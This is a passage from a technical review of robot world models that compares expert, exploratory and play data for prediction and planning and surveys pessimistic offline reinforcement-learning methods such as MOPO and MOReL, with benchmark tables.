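CureWM's improved predictions left the robot's average success on LIBERO almost unchanged, at 96.6 per cent compared with 96.8 for the baseline. The policy was already close to perfect, so it had little room to improve. The model before extra training did slightly better than both, at 98.7 per cent.

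In RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, one version of the training made the model better at distinguishing original from altered actions, but after 5,000 steps on altered grasping runs, its success at opening a drawer fell from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. One likely reason is that Cosmos Policy uses the same network to choose actions and predict their outcomes, so training on a failed run also teaches it to imitate the failing actions. When Xu and colleagues stopped training it to imitate the actions in failed runs, success rose to 20 of 30 on the drawer and from 23 of 30 back to 30 on a task with double doors. An agent with a separate policy and world model might avoid this problem.

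A test on a real robot arm came closer to training only on successes. The researchers took Ctrl-World, a video model pretrained on a large robot dataset, and adapted it to a new scene using successful demonstrations of the arm picking up a cup and placing it elsewhere. For 65 of 71 action sequences that failed in reality, the adapted model predicted a video closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure.

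CureWM made such errors on 10 of 30 new demonstrations, compared with 27 of 30 after further training on successes alone. It also used more data, adding 90 failures and 24 successful altered runs to the baseline's 31 successes. Adding only the 24 altered successes did not reduce errors in the first of the two tests, so the failures were probably essential.

The automatic measure somewhat exaggerated how often the model wrongly predicted success. Of 15 predictions for failing actions, it counted 13 as successes before the repair and 6 afterwards. Three people who did not know which model had made each video counted 8 before and none afterwards. Both sets of counts suggest that the repair helped.

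### Can a model learn about failure from successes?

The main counterexample is Prophet, the video model from *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, which generated believable videos of failures after fine-tuning on successes alone. This may be because it had already trained on more than 31 million sampled trajectories from many robots and tasks. An action that no demonstrator took in BRIDGE, the robot dataset used for fine-tuning, may resemble something another robot did in that earlier data.

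A comparison with Cosmos-Predict2, the general video model Prophet started from, supports this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned both models on the same BRIDGE data and measured how well the direction of movement in each generated video matched the real one, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. With 150 demonstrations of closing a drawer, Prophet scored 0.22 and Cosmos-Predict2 scored 0.14. With all 36,243 training trajectories, the scores were 0.22 and 0.21. Prophet's earlier robot training may therefore help most when new data is scarce, though its longer memory and other changes may also contribute.

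Measuring only image quality would have hidden this difference. Genie Envisioner, another model in the drawer test, produced frames that were closer to the real ones pixel by pixel than Prophet's, but its movement score was only 0.12. Some of the models produced sharp, realistic videos in which the robot grasped the wrong object or followed the wrong path.

However, these scores compare each prediction with a recording of the same actions, so they cover only actions that someone took. The evidence that Prophet can predict failures consists of example images. Xu and colleagues ran a set of failing actions on a robot and counted how often their model, Ctrl-World, predicted the failure, but the Prophet researchers did not run such a test. The LIBERO version of Prophet is even weaker evidence, because its fine-tuning data included runs by a trained policy as well as the original demonstrations.

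Policy training inside Prophet gives some indirect evidence that the model learned what other actions would do. The training method compares each imagined attempt with others in its group, so it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt appears to succeed. Three policies trained this way improved on a real robot arm, with success rates rising from 35–52 per cent to 60–82 per cent. Prophet must therefore have distinguished some better actions from worse ones, although these results don't measure how accurately it predicted failures.

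Prophet also learned patterns unrelated to the robot's actions. While recording demonstrations of pulling a tissue from a box, the human operators sometimes moved the box by hand, and Prophet occasionally predicted similar movements in its rollouts. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* presents this as a sign of fidelity to the data. For a planner it is an error, because no command to the robot will make a person move the box.

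### Do models fail in the same way as the real system?

A model that generates failures may still generate the wrong ones. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested this by running the same robot policies in a reference environment and in seven world models, including Ctrl-World and a later version of Cosmos-Predict. Their most detailed results cover five policies on 20 tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots. They also repeated the reference runs to measure how much the results vary by chance.

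Failures were classed as planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, or execution errors, such as dropping the right one. The models' estimates of how often each type occurred were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, while repeated reference runs differed by 6 points.

The models were even less reliable at predicting the stage at which a policy fails. For each stage of a task, the researchers correlated the policies' failure rates in the model with those in the reference environment. The average correlation was between −0.12 and 0.10 for the seven models, compared with 0.90 for repeated reference runs. In a task that involves arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66 per cent of reference runs. In a model called DreamDojo, it failed to do so in only 6 per cent of runs, and most of the failures occurred at the later placing stage.

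Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene that made a policy much less reliable. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success from 100 per cent to zero. Four models predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such changes, 95 per cent of the models' predictions understated the effect. The researchers had chosen changes with large effects, which made understatement the more likely error, but an evaluator that misses such effects will still make a policy look more robust than it is.

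These results extend the evidence beyond single predictions. In each test the policy responded to the model's generated images, so an early error could change later actions and images. But the benchmark varied the scene and the policy rather than comparing different actions from the same state, so action insensitivity is only one possible cause of the errors. Zhang and colleagues also evaluated complete systems that differed in architecture, control interface and training history, so their results don't show that expert-only data caused the errors or that exploratory data would remove them.

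## Does exploratory data work better than expert data, and what mixture works best?

Several research groups have tested more directly whether exploratory data helps by training the same kind of agent or model on data from different sources. Purely exploratory data can prepare a model for many tasks, but for a single difficult task it usually works less well than data from an agent pursuing that task. Combining the two often works best, though the combined dataset is sometimes also the largest. The best proportion varies from task to task.

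### How Plan2Explore collects data

Chen and colleagues collected exploratory data with Plan2Explore, which Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues introduced in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020). The agent first explores without any task reward, then receives a reward function and has to learn the task from the data it has already recorded.

During exploration, the agent trains five small networks alongside its world model. Each network receives the current latent state and an action, and predicts the encoder's description of the next image. The networks start from different random weights and see the data in different orders. Where data is plentiful, they learn to make similar predictions. Where it is scarce, their predictions differ, and this ensemble disagreement is the agent's reward:

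D(s, a) = 1/(K − 1) × Σ (μ_k(s, a) − μ̄(s, a))², summed over the K networks.

Here μ_k is the prediction of network *k*, and μ̄ is the average prediction. Suppose each network predicts a single number. If the five predictions are 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, the reward is 0.005. If they are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the reward is 2.5, 500 times as much.

Exploration repeats these steps:

1. The world model and the five networks train on all the data so far.
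2. An exploration policy trains in imagined rollouts, with disagreement as its reward.
3. The policy acts in the real environment, and the agent adds the results to its data.

Because the policy trains in imagination, it can learn to head for places several steps beyond anything in the recordings. Sekar and colleagues also tested a version that looked only one step ahead. With its data, the simulated cheetah later scored 9 out of 1,000 at running, compared with 784 for the full method.

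An agent rewarded for prediction error instead could keep watching coin tosses forever, because they never become predictable. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) describes a Dreamer agent that fixated on randomly moving walls instead of exploring. Rewarding disagreement should avoid this problem, because with enough data all five networks predict the same average outcome and the reward fades.

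### What exploratory data is good for

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, using camera images. They collected 3.5 million steps without a task reward and then trained a policy for each task in imagination. They did the same with data from random actions and from a curiosity method that rewards prediction error. The last column of the table shows results for an ordinary online Dreamer agent, which had the task reward from the start and collected its own data.

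| Task | Plan2Explore | Curiosity | Random actions | Online Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 tasks | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |
| Cheetah, run | 784 | 496 | 1 | 889 |
| Hopper, hop | 433 | 390 | 12 | 337 |
| Quadruped, walk | 183 | 368 | 130 | 921 |
| Finger, turn (hard) | 271 | 290 | 464 | 436 |

Agents trained on Plan2Explore's data reached about 81 per cent of the online agent's average score, even though the policy that collected the data had no information about the tasks. Results varied widely between tasks, and on the quadruped the online agent scored five times as high. The online agent may have done better because its data was relevant to the task, because that data showed the consequences of its own mistakes, or both.

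In a second experiment, Sekar and colleagues changed the goal. They took the data that a Dreamer agent had collected while learning to run forwards and used it to train policies for running backwards and for flipping in either direction. These policies did about as well as policies trained on random data, whereas Plan2Explore's data worked well for all four tasks. Exploratory data is therefore most valuable when the eventual task is unknown at the time of recording.

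When the task becomes known only after exploration, a little task-directed experience can make up much of the difference. After a million exploratory steps and 150,000 steps with the task reward, the Plan2Explore agent averaged 644 over eight tasks. A Dreamer agent that had the reward for all 1.15 million steps averaged 700. The average was only 155 when the exploratory phase used random actions, so the short task phase could not make up for poor exploration.

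### Offline agents trained on exploratory data

Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison of Active, Passive and Tandem agents on all 31 tasks, this time using Plan2Explore's disagreement reward to guide data collection. The Active agent now had one policy that explored and collected all the data, and another that learned the task.

The offline agents usually performed worse than the Active agent with task-directed data, but with exploratory data the Passive agents generally outperformed the Active agent and the Tandem agents matched it in most cases. On some tasks, the Passive agents did as well as an online agent that pursued the task reward throughout.

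In the first comparison, the Active agent is a weaker baseline than it seems, because its task policy no longer collected data and so could no longer learn directly from its own mistakes. The Passive agent also had the complete dataset from its first update. Chen and colleagues recognize this problem, so they added the comparison with the task-directed online agent. Matching that agent is stronger evidence that broad coverage can make up for the lack of self-correction.

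On hard tasks, however, broad coverage was not enough. Agents trained only on exploratory data did far worse than those with task-directed data at using camera images to make a four-legged robot run, and at picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. In the image version of Reacher Hard, where a two-jointed arm must touch a small target, the Passive agent did much worse than even the Active agent's task policy.

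In the version of Reacher Hard that uses direct measurements, the Passive agent scored poorly even though its world-model loss stayed low. Broad exploration had covered most states, including those far from any useful route, so the model could predict the agent's movements accurately even when they didn't help complete the task.

### Why pure exploration wastes data

An agent can earn a disagreement reward by reaching any unfamiliar situation, whether or not it is relevant to the task. A four-legged robot can earn it by rolling over or twisting its legs into new positions, and has no particular reason to practise running steadily. Chen and colleagues found that the exploratory datasets contained many trajectories irrelevant to the task, and argue that these interfered with learning the policy.

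Dreamer's short imagined rollouts help explain the interference. Suppose the agent earns a reward only at a target, and 1 in 100 of the recorded states where rollouts start is close enough to reach it within a 16-step rollout. Then at least 99 per cent of the imagined rollouts will end without a reward. The critic can pass value back from the target to more distant states, but only after some rollouts have reached the target. This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation of the failure on Reacher Hard, where rewards are sparse.

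Some tasks also require a model to be especially accurate in a small part of the state space. For running, the model must accurately predict how each foot meets the ground during a fast stride, and an explorer may record very few such strides. Uniform data has the same drawback in Ross and Bagnell's theory.

### Rewarding the task and exploration together

Chen and colleagues tried to keep exploration closer to the task by giving the data-collecting policy a mixed reward:

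r = w_task × r_task + w_expl × r_disag, with w_task + w_expl = 1.

r_task is the task reward and r_disag is the ensemble disagreement. The policy pursues only the task when w_expl = 0 and only explores when w_expl = 1. For the tests, the researchers used a separate policy that learned only the task.

In the point-mass maze, an agent with equal weights covered the space much more evenly than the purely task-directed agent, but still concentrated on the area near the goal. Of the weights that Chen and colleagues tried on three tasks, these worked best:

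| Task | Input | Best w_expl |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruped Run | Camera images | 0.5 |
| Point Mass Maze | Camera images | 0.9 |
| Pick-Place | Direct measurements | 0.9 |

On Quadruped Run, weighting exploration and task reward equally could beat using task reward alone, especially for Passive agents. More surprisingly, the best mixture on Pick-Place gave exploration nine times the weight of the task reward, even though pure exploration did badly there. A small task reward may have been enough to keep bringing the arm back to the object.

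The effect of these weights depends on the sizes of the two rewards, so a weight of 0.5 does not mean that half the recordings are exploratory. In the original version of Plan2Explore, for example, Sekar and colleagues multiplied disagreement by 10,000. Disagreement also shrinks as the model learns, so with a fixed weight the behaviour will gradually shift towards the task unless the agent rescales disagreement.

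Mixing rewards also differs from mixing datasets. A policy with a mixed reward can explore around a partly completed task, such as by trying different ways to hold an object it has just picked up. Adding separate exploratory recordings to a set of demonstrations may not produce such examples. Chen and colleagues recommend collecting exploratory data alongside demonstrations. Their results, including the earlier finding that mixing early and late experience usually helped, make this plausible. But they didn't train agents on demonstrations combined with different amounts of Plan2Explore data, so their results don't show how much to collect.

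### Fifty recordings from each source

Hansen and Wang (2026) compared a wider range of data sources in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They pretrained a 350-million-parameter model, based on Dreamer 4, on 200 simulated tasks. They then fine-tuned it on recordings of ten of those tasks and ten new ones, with 50 trajectories per task from each source.

The "no-op" recordings show what happens when the agent takes no action. In the human-play recordings, people controlled the agent from a keyboard without pursuing the task. The curiosity-driven policy looked for situations where an internal signal suggested the model was unreliable.

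After fine-tuning, the agent used MPC to plan with the model. The planning scores below run from 0 to 1 and are averages over three episodes on each of ten tasks. The last two columns show how accurately the model predicted video of the new tasks, in decibels relative to repeating the last frame. A negative number means repeating the frame would have been more accurate.

| Fine-tuning data | Planning, new tasks | Planning, familiar tasks | Predicting expert recordings (dB) | Predicting human play (dB) |
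|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 0.256 | −14.22 | −10.82 |
| No-op | 0.163 | 0.316 | −0.09 | 1.41 |
| Random actions | 0.228 | 0.286 | 1.74 | 3.59 |
| Curiosity | 0.325 | 0.332 | 2.66 | 3.35 |
| Expert | 0.362 | 0.355 | 2.64 | 3.04 |
| Human play | 0.362 | 0.384 | 2.20 | 5.58 |
| All combined | 0.390 | 0.308 | 3.41 | 4.63 |

These results show that exploratory data does not always work better than expert data. On the new tasks, expert data led to better planning than curiosity-driven data and much better planning than random data. Fine-tuning on random or no-op data made the agent plan worse than it did without fine-tuning.

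But expert data had an advantage only in planning. It did not generally produce a more accurate model. Models trained on curiosity-driven data predicted expert recordings as well as those trained on expert data, and models trained on either curiosity-driven or random data predicted human play better.

One explanation is the choice of test. Hansen and Wang point out that their tasks are goal-directed, so the planning scores mainly measure the model's accuracy in the narrow set of states that lead to a goal. Expert data is concentrated in those states. Another data source could do better on a test that started from unusual positions or changed the goal.

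The planner's design may also have given expert data an advantage. It started each search from the output of a policy trained by behavioural cloning and considered only 32 candidate plans in each of three rounds. If fine-tuning updated that policy too, the policy would have learned to perform the task from expert recordings and to do nothing from no-op recordings. This could explain why no-op data greatly improved the model's predictions of new tasks but made planning worse. In that case, the planning scores would partly measure how useful the data was for imitation.

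It also matters that the model had already seen a wide range of behaviour. Its pretraining data included random actions and deliberately disturbed expert behaviour, with 260 episodes for each of the 200 tasks. The expert recordings added detail about new tasks to this broad experience. Lu and colleagues' world-model agent, which failed, had only expert data to learn from.

### Was the combined dataset better or just bigger?

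The combined data gave the best score on the new tasks, 0.390, but that dataset was probably larger than the others. Each source supplied 50 trajectories per task, so pooling all five would give 250. A fair test of the mixture would take ten trajectories per task from each source, or compare the pool with 250 expert trajectories per task.

On the familiar tasks, the combined data scored 0.308, below expert data, human play and curiosity-driven data. This counts against a general advantage for mixtures. The model already predicted these tasks well, and its accuracy after fine-tuning hardly depended on the data source, so there may have been little left for a mixture to improve.

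Chance could also explain these differences, because each planning score comes from only 30 episodes. The 0.028 difference between combined and expert data on the new tasks could easily be noise. The gap between expert and random data is larger, at 0.134, and is in the same direction on the familiar tasks.

Human play is the most consistent source in the table, matching expert data on the new tasks and scoring highest on the familiar ones. People at a keyboard can steer towards interesting objects and recover from mistakes, so their play may combine competent control with variety. But a study of real robots reached a less favourable conclusion about human play.

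### Robot play and human play

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) let a robot arm play by itself, sometimes overnight. A vision-language model proposed instructions based on the scene, such as pushing an object forward, and a trained robot policy tried to carry them out. The wording varied, and small changes to it could make the policy behave quite differently. The data contained purposeful movements along with many missed grasps, collisions and slips.

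Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained video model on six hours of either robot play, human play or human demonstrations. They tested each model on more than 500 clips recorded with over 20 robot policies, and measured how different the predicted and real images looked, so lower numbers are better. The last column shows results with five times as much robot play.

| Event in the clip | Demonstrations, 6 h | Human play, 6 h | Robot play, 6 h | Robot play, 30 h |
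|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Slide | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| Slip | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Deformation | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

With six hours of data, the three models predicted successes about equally well. The model trained on robot play was better at predicting every kind of failure or difficult contact, and its error on missed grasps was about 18 per cent lower than with demonstrations. Models trained on demonstrations often predicted success when the real attempt failed. The broader data did not make the model worse at predicting success here, probably because the robot was still attempting recognizable tasks.

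The researchers then used the models to predict the success rates of 18 robot policies. The robot-play model's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the real results. The human-play model did worst and often produced blurry images. Yin and colleagues suggest that varied data can hurt when it doesn't resemble the behaviour of the policies being tested. A person may push and turn objects in ways that a robot policy never would.

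In Hansen and Wang's study, too, the data source closest to the test recordings tended to give the best predictions. Robot play may have had the same advantage here, since the test clips also came from robot policies. The advantage is legitimate if the model will be used with such policies, but it doesn't show that robot play covers more of the world in general.

Yin and colleagues also trained policies inside the models. With the robot-play model, success on the real robot improved by up to 65 per cent. With the demonstration model, training became unstable because the policy exploited failures that the model had predicted incorrectly, and real success rates fell. The amount of data may have contributed, because there were 30 hours of robot play but only six of demonstrations.

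### Similar success rates, different coverage

Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) come closer to separating quality from coverage in *Beyond Validation Loss*. They trained robot policies to imitate demonstrations and compared an earlier version of each policy with the final one.

Sun and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the share of starting positions from which a policy succeeds at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose one policy succeeds half the time from each of two starting positions, while another always succeeds from one and always fails from the other. Both have an average success rate of 50 per cent. With ten attempts from each position, however, the first policy will almost certainly succeed at least once from both, while the second will succeed from only one. The first policy therefore has higher coverage, although coverage does not directly measure how many states a policy visits.

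As training continued, the policies became more reliable from easy starting positions but lost the ability to succeed from some hard ones. Earlier versions therefore had similar average success rates to the final ones but higher coverage.

For two simulated robot-arm tasks, Sun and colleagues trained world models on 200 demonstrations plus 1,000 rollouts from either the earlier or the final policy. They kept the failed rollouts as well as the successful ones. Data from the earlier policy gave lower prediction error on held-out episodes at every horizon they tested. At the second predicted step, the errors were:

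| Task | Earlier policy's rollouts | Final policy's rollouts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threading | 0.1033 | 0.1059 | 2.5% |
| Mug Cleanup | 0.1275 | 0.1291 | 1.2% |

The improvement is small, but the two datasets were unusually well matched. They contained the same demonstrations and the same number of rollouts, and the policies that produced the rollouts had similar success rates.

The difference was larger on a real robot that pushed a T-shaped block. Each world model learned from the same demonstrations, plus 200 rollouts from one of the two policies. Sun and colleagues tested the models on 100 rollouts from versions of the policy between the earlier and final ones. The first measure in this table is pixel accuracy in decibels (higher is better), and the second is the same kind of visual difference score Yin and colleagues used (lower is better).

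| Predicted frames | Accuracy, earlier policy | Accuracy, final policy | Visual difference, earlier policy | Visual difference, final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 27.9 | 26.8 | 0.112 | 0.120 |
| Next four | 25.2 | 24.1 | 0.136 | 0.145 |

A 1.1-decibel difference corresponds to a squared pixel error about 22 per cent lower. But the earlier policy was also more successful on the real robot, by 10 per cent on a single attempt and 20 per cent over five. Because quality differed as well as coverage, this larger result is less clear evidence about coverage than the simulated results. None of these tests used the world models to control a robot, so the effect on performance is unknown.

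Together with the earlier comparisons, these results suggest that data quality and coverage help in different ways. Coverage helps a model predict what happens when the agent leaves its usual route. Skilled behaviour provides examples of success, many from states that an undirected explorer rarely reaches. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, likewise calls the two kinds of data complementary and argues that planning and recovery require both.

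### Why random actions are often poor exploration

Random actions counter the action insensitivity that expert data can cause, because they don't depend on the situation.

Savov, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments*, found that recordings of a random agent in platform games were enough to train a model that responded to the controls. But the random agent had difficulty reaching new parts of the games, so they trained a second agent to seek places where the model was uncertain, and fine-tuned the model on that agent's recordings. Fine-tuning improved image accuracy by up to 7.4 decibels. Part of this gain may have come from extra training on each game, since the original model had to cover many games at once.

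Random actions reach distant states slowly because they tend to cancel each other out. An agent that moves left or right at random along a line needs 10,000 moves on average to get 100 squares from its starting point in either direction, while one that keeps going the same way needs 100. Similarly, when a robot applies random forces to its joints, each push soon meets an opposing one and the body never settles into a stride. This probably explains why random data was almost useless for teaching the simulated cheetah to run.

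Tasks with several stages are harder still. In the toy maze, a random agent has a 1 in 4 chance of choosing the correct move at each step, so its chance of following a particular eight-move route is 1 in 65,536. Random behaviour can also end the recording early where mistakes are dangerous. In *One Life to Learn* (2025), a random agent survived for 100 steps on average in a hostile game world called Crafter-OO, while an agent guided by a language model, with no rewards or set goals, survived for about 400.

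Random actions can still be enough when the important states are easy to reach. In Sekar and colleagues' tests, random actions beat Plan2Explore at making a robotic finger turn an object to a target, and scored 963 out of 1,000 at keeping a pole balanced on a cart. The pole starts close to upright, so even random movements produce relevant data.

For harder tasks, random actions can be more useful if a skilled policy first brings the agent to an interesting place. In their pretraining data, Hansen and Wang sometimes added noise to an expert's actions to push the agent into an unusual state, then let the expert take over again in the same episode, so the recording shows both the mistake and the recovery. They did not test this kind of data on its own in their fine-tuning comparison, so it remains unclear whether it works better than the same amount of expert and random data recorded separately.

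## Can a cautious algorithm make up for narrow data?

Better data is not always available, so many researchers on offline training change the algorithm instead. The usual change is to add pessimism, which makes the agent avoid, or assign low value to, states and actions that the data covers poorly. On some benchmarks, pessimism now removes most of the disadvantage of narrow data. But it works by keeping the agent near what the data covers, and it doesn't teach the agent what to do if something pushes it elsewhere.

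### How MOPO penalizes uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, took MBPO, the agent that learns from short imagined rollouts, and ran it on a fixed dataset. Their main change was to the reward that the policy receives in imagination:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here u(s, a) estimates how wrong the model's prediction could be for that state and action, and λ sets the price of uncertainty.

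In this invented example, a walking robot makes a single decision. Its data contains many ordinary steps and almost no leaps, and the model wrongly predicts that a leap would go very well. The last four columns show the penalized reward for different values of λ, with the agent's choice in bold.

| Action | Predicted reward | True reward | u | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
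| Step | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.975 | **0.9** | 0.5 |
| Leap | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | **1.6** | **1.25** | 0.2 | −5.4 |
| Stand still | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** |

With little or no penalty, the robot leaps and earns 0.2. With a moderate penalty, it takes an ordinary step. With a heavy penalty, it stands still, because even an ordinary step carries some uncertainty.

The method depends on u being high where the model is wrong. If u for the leap were 0.1 instead of 0.7, the leap would score 1.4 at λ = 2 and the robot would choose it. Something like this happened in Lu and colleagues' experiments, where models trained on expert data gave unfamiliar states a lower penalty than models trained on medium data did.

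MOPO comes with a guarantee for the ideal case, in which λu is always at least as large as the harm that the model's error can do. Write V(π) for a policy's true return, Ṽ(π) for its penalized return in the model, and ε(π) for the total discounted uncertainty along its imagined rollouts. If π̂ is the policy with the highest penalized return, then for any other policy π

V(π̂) ≥ Ṽ(π̂) ≥ Ṽ(π) ≥ V(π) − 2λε(π).

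The first step holds because, with a large enough penalty, no policy's penalized return exceeds its true return. The second holds because π̂ has the highest penalized return. In the last step, the model's estimate of π's return may be too low by up to λε(π), and the penalty subtracts the same amount again.

The final expression includes the target policy's uncertainty but not the learned policy's, because training penalizes policies for entering regions the data covers poorly. Ross and Bagnell's bound, by contrast, required the data to cover both the target policy and whatever policy training produced.

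In practice, nobody has an estimate of u that meets this condition. MOPO trains several networks that each predict the next state and how much it might vary, and uses the largest predicted spread as u. Yu and colleagues say this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. They also tune λ. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount is 0.99, the theory's value for λ is 99, which could make an agent extremely cautious.

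### MOReL and RAMBO

*MOReL* (2020) uses a cutoff instead of a sliding penalty, classifying each state-action pair as known or unknown. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a pair is unknown if the predictions of several models differ by more than a threshold. An imagined rollout that reaches an unknown pair moves permanently to an artificial state called HALT, where it receives a large negative reward.

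*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes MOPO and MOReL as otherwise similar. Yu and colleagues suggest that MOPO's softer rule may help because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. The method in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts in poorly supported regions, as MOReL does, but it gives no further reward there, whereas MOReL gives a large penalty.

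*RAMBO-RL* (2022) trains the model adversarially instead of using an explicit uncertainty penalty. It alters the model's predicted transitions to worsen the policy's performance, so a policy that relies on a doubtful prediction loses its advantage when that prediction changes.

### What pessimism can guarantee with expert data

RAMBO's approach resembles a theoretical algorithm by Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*. It has three steps:

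1. Find the model in a chosen class that fits the data best.
2. Keep every model in the class whose predictions on the recorded state-action pairs are close to that one's.
3. Rate each policy by its return in the least favourable of the remaining models, and choose the policy with the highest rating.

Suppose that the class contains the true dynamics and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy π̂ satisfies

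V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ k/(1 − γ)² × √(C(π*) × ln(k′|M|/δ) / n)

for every comparison policy π*. Here *n* is the number of recorded transitions, |M| is the number of models in the class, and k and k′ are constants. C(π*) measures how much larger a model's squared error can be on the pairs that π* visits than on the data. It is never larger than the mismatch coefficient from Ross and Bagnell's bound, c(π*).

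The data therefore only has to cover the policy one wants to match. This condition is called single-policy coverage, and expert data satisfies it best when the expert is the target, because C is then 1.

In the toy maze, this guarantee strongly favours expert data. The bound depends on *n*/C, which is 800/1 = 800 for the expert log. For the exploratory log with one expert episode added, the mismatch coefficient was 101. If C is that large, *n*/C is 808/101 = 8, and the bound on the gap to the expert is ten times as tight for the expert log, although the other log covers nine times as many state-action pairs. C could be smaller if the models in the class generalise from one square to others.

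Uehara and Sun also show that structure in the environment can relax the requirement. If the way each part of the state changes depends on only a few factors, the data needs to cover combinations of those factors, not every complete state. Nam and colleagues used a similar idea to argue that a model could handle new combinations of familiar parts.

The guarantee requires the true dynamics to be in the model class, which is hard to ensure for a robot that touches objects, and step 3 is hard to compute for neural networks. More fundamentally, the guarantee covers only the return from the environment's usual starting states. If someone shoves the robot off the expert's route, the data may not cover any policy that starts from there, in which case C is unbounded unless the model class itself rules out the wrong predictions.

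The practical algorithms have the same gap. In the robot's new position, every action may be about equally uncertain. MOPO then subtracts roughly the same amount from each action's predicted reward, so their ranking doesn't change and still depends on a model that has no data there. In MOReL, every action then leads to HALT, so none is better than another. The imagined rollouts also start from recorded states and stop at the boundary, so the policy never practises returning from beyond it.

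Pessimism helps with one of the four kinds of robustness, staying on course from the usual start, because it makes the agent less likely to choose actions that take it outside the states the data cover. Recovering from a disturbance requires either data from the states it leads to or a model that generalizes correctly to them.

### D4RL from 2020 to 2025

The standard test of these algorithms is D4RL, a collection of datasets from Fu and colleagues. The figures below are averages of the scores that Yu and colleagues reported for three simulated robots (a cheetah, a hopper and a walker). A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches an expert. BRAC-v, a cautious algorithm without a world model, penalizes a policy for differing from the behaviour policy. Later papers call "mixed" data medium-replay.

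| Data | Behavioural cloning | BRAC-v | MBPO (no penalty) | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 13.5 | 14.6 | 20.2 |
| Medium | 23.9 | 53.0 | 15.3 | 29.4 |
| Mixed | 20.5 | 15.9 | 39.8 | 53.2 |
| Medium-expert | 51.4 | 37.6 | 24.4 | 43.9 |

The penalty helped on average with every kind of data, but it did not make up for narrow data. Without the penalty, MBPO scored 39.8 on mixed data, more than MOPO scored with it on medium data, which came from a single partly trained policy. Yu and colleagues suggest that the actions in medium data vary too little for a model to generalize well. BRAC-v, by contrast, had its best average on medium data and a poor one on mixed data.

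These scores are now out of date. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) compiles more recent results on the same three robots. EDAC is a model-free method that uses the lowest of several value estimates. VIPO, from 2025, uses a world model and penalizes inconsistent value estimates. NEUBAY, Ni and colleagues' own method, has no penalty.

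| Data | EDAC | MOPO | VIPO | NEUBAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.4 | 25.9 | 32.0 | 31.9 |
| Medium | 86.7 | 73.3 | 93.6 | 79.7 |
| Medium-replay | 83.1 | 87.1 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| Medium-expert | 110.6 | 95.1 | 113.6 | 115.0 |

MOPO's average nearly doubled, from 36.7 to 70.3, so part of the progress since 2020 probably comes from revised datasets and better tuning. Even so, the gap between medium and replay data has almost disappeared for the best cautious method, VIPO, which scored 93.6 on medium data and 95.1 on replay data.

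This is the best evidence that a cautious algorithm can make up for narrow data, but the benchmark favours such algorithms. The agent receives exact positions and speeds, and each of Yu and colleagues' medium datasets held a million transitions. The behaviour policy also chose its actions with some randomness, which helps a model separate the effect of an action from the effect of the situation. Neither table includes purely expert data.

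NeoRL, a similar benchmark, uses more deterministic behaviour policies, so its data have narrower coverage. On the three robots' tasks, VIPO averaged 73.3 on NeoRL and 83.6 on D4RL, while NEUBAY averaged 64.7 and 80.1. Narrower coverage could explain the lower NeoRL scores, but the two benchmarks also differ in how good their behaviour policies are.

### The same comparison with camera images

Lu and colleagues built V-D4RL to repeat this kind of test with camera images. Some of its walker and cheetah results were cited earlier as evidence that offline Dreamer agents fail on expert data. The full range of datasets shows where caution helps. DrQ+BC is a model-free agent that maximizes estimated value but is penalized for departing from the recorded action. Each cell gives the walker's score, then the cheetah's.

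| Data | Average return of the data | Offline DreamerV2 | DrQ+BC | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.2 / 0.7 | 28.7 / 31.7 | 5.5 / 5.8 | 2.0 / 0.0 |
| Mixed | 14.5 / 19.1 | 56.5 / 61.6 | 28.7 / 44.8 | 16.5 / 25.0 |
| Medium | 44.0 / 52.4 | 34.1 / 17.2 | 46.8 / 53.0 | 40.9 / 51.6 |
| Medium-expert | 70.4 / 70.7 | 43.9 / 10.4 | 86.4 / 50.6 | 47.7 / 57.5 |
| Expert | 97.0 / 89.1 | 4.8 / 10.9 | 68.4 / 34.5 | 91.5 / 67.4 |

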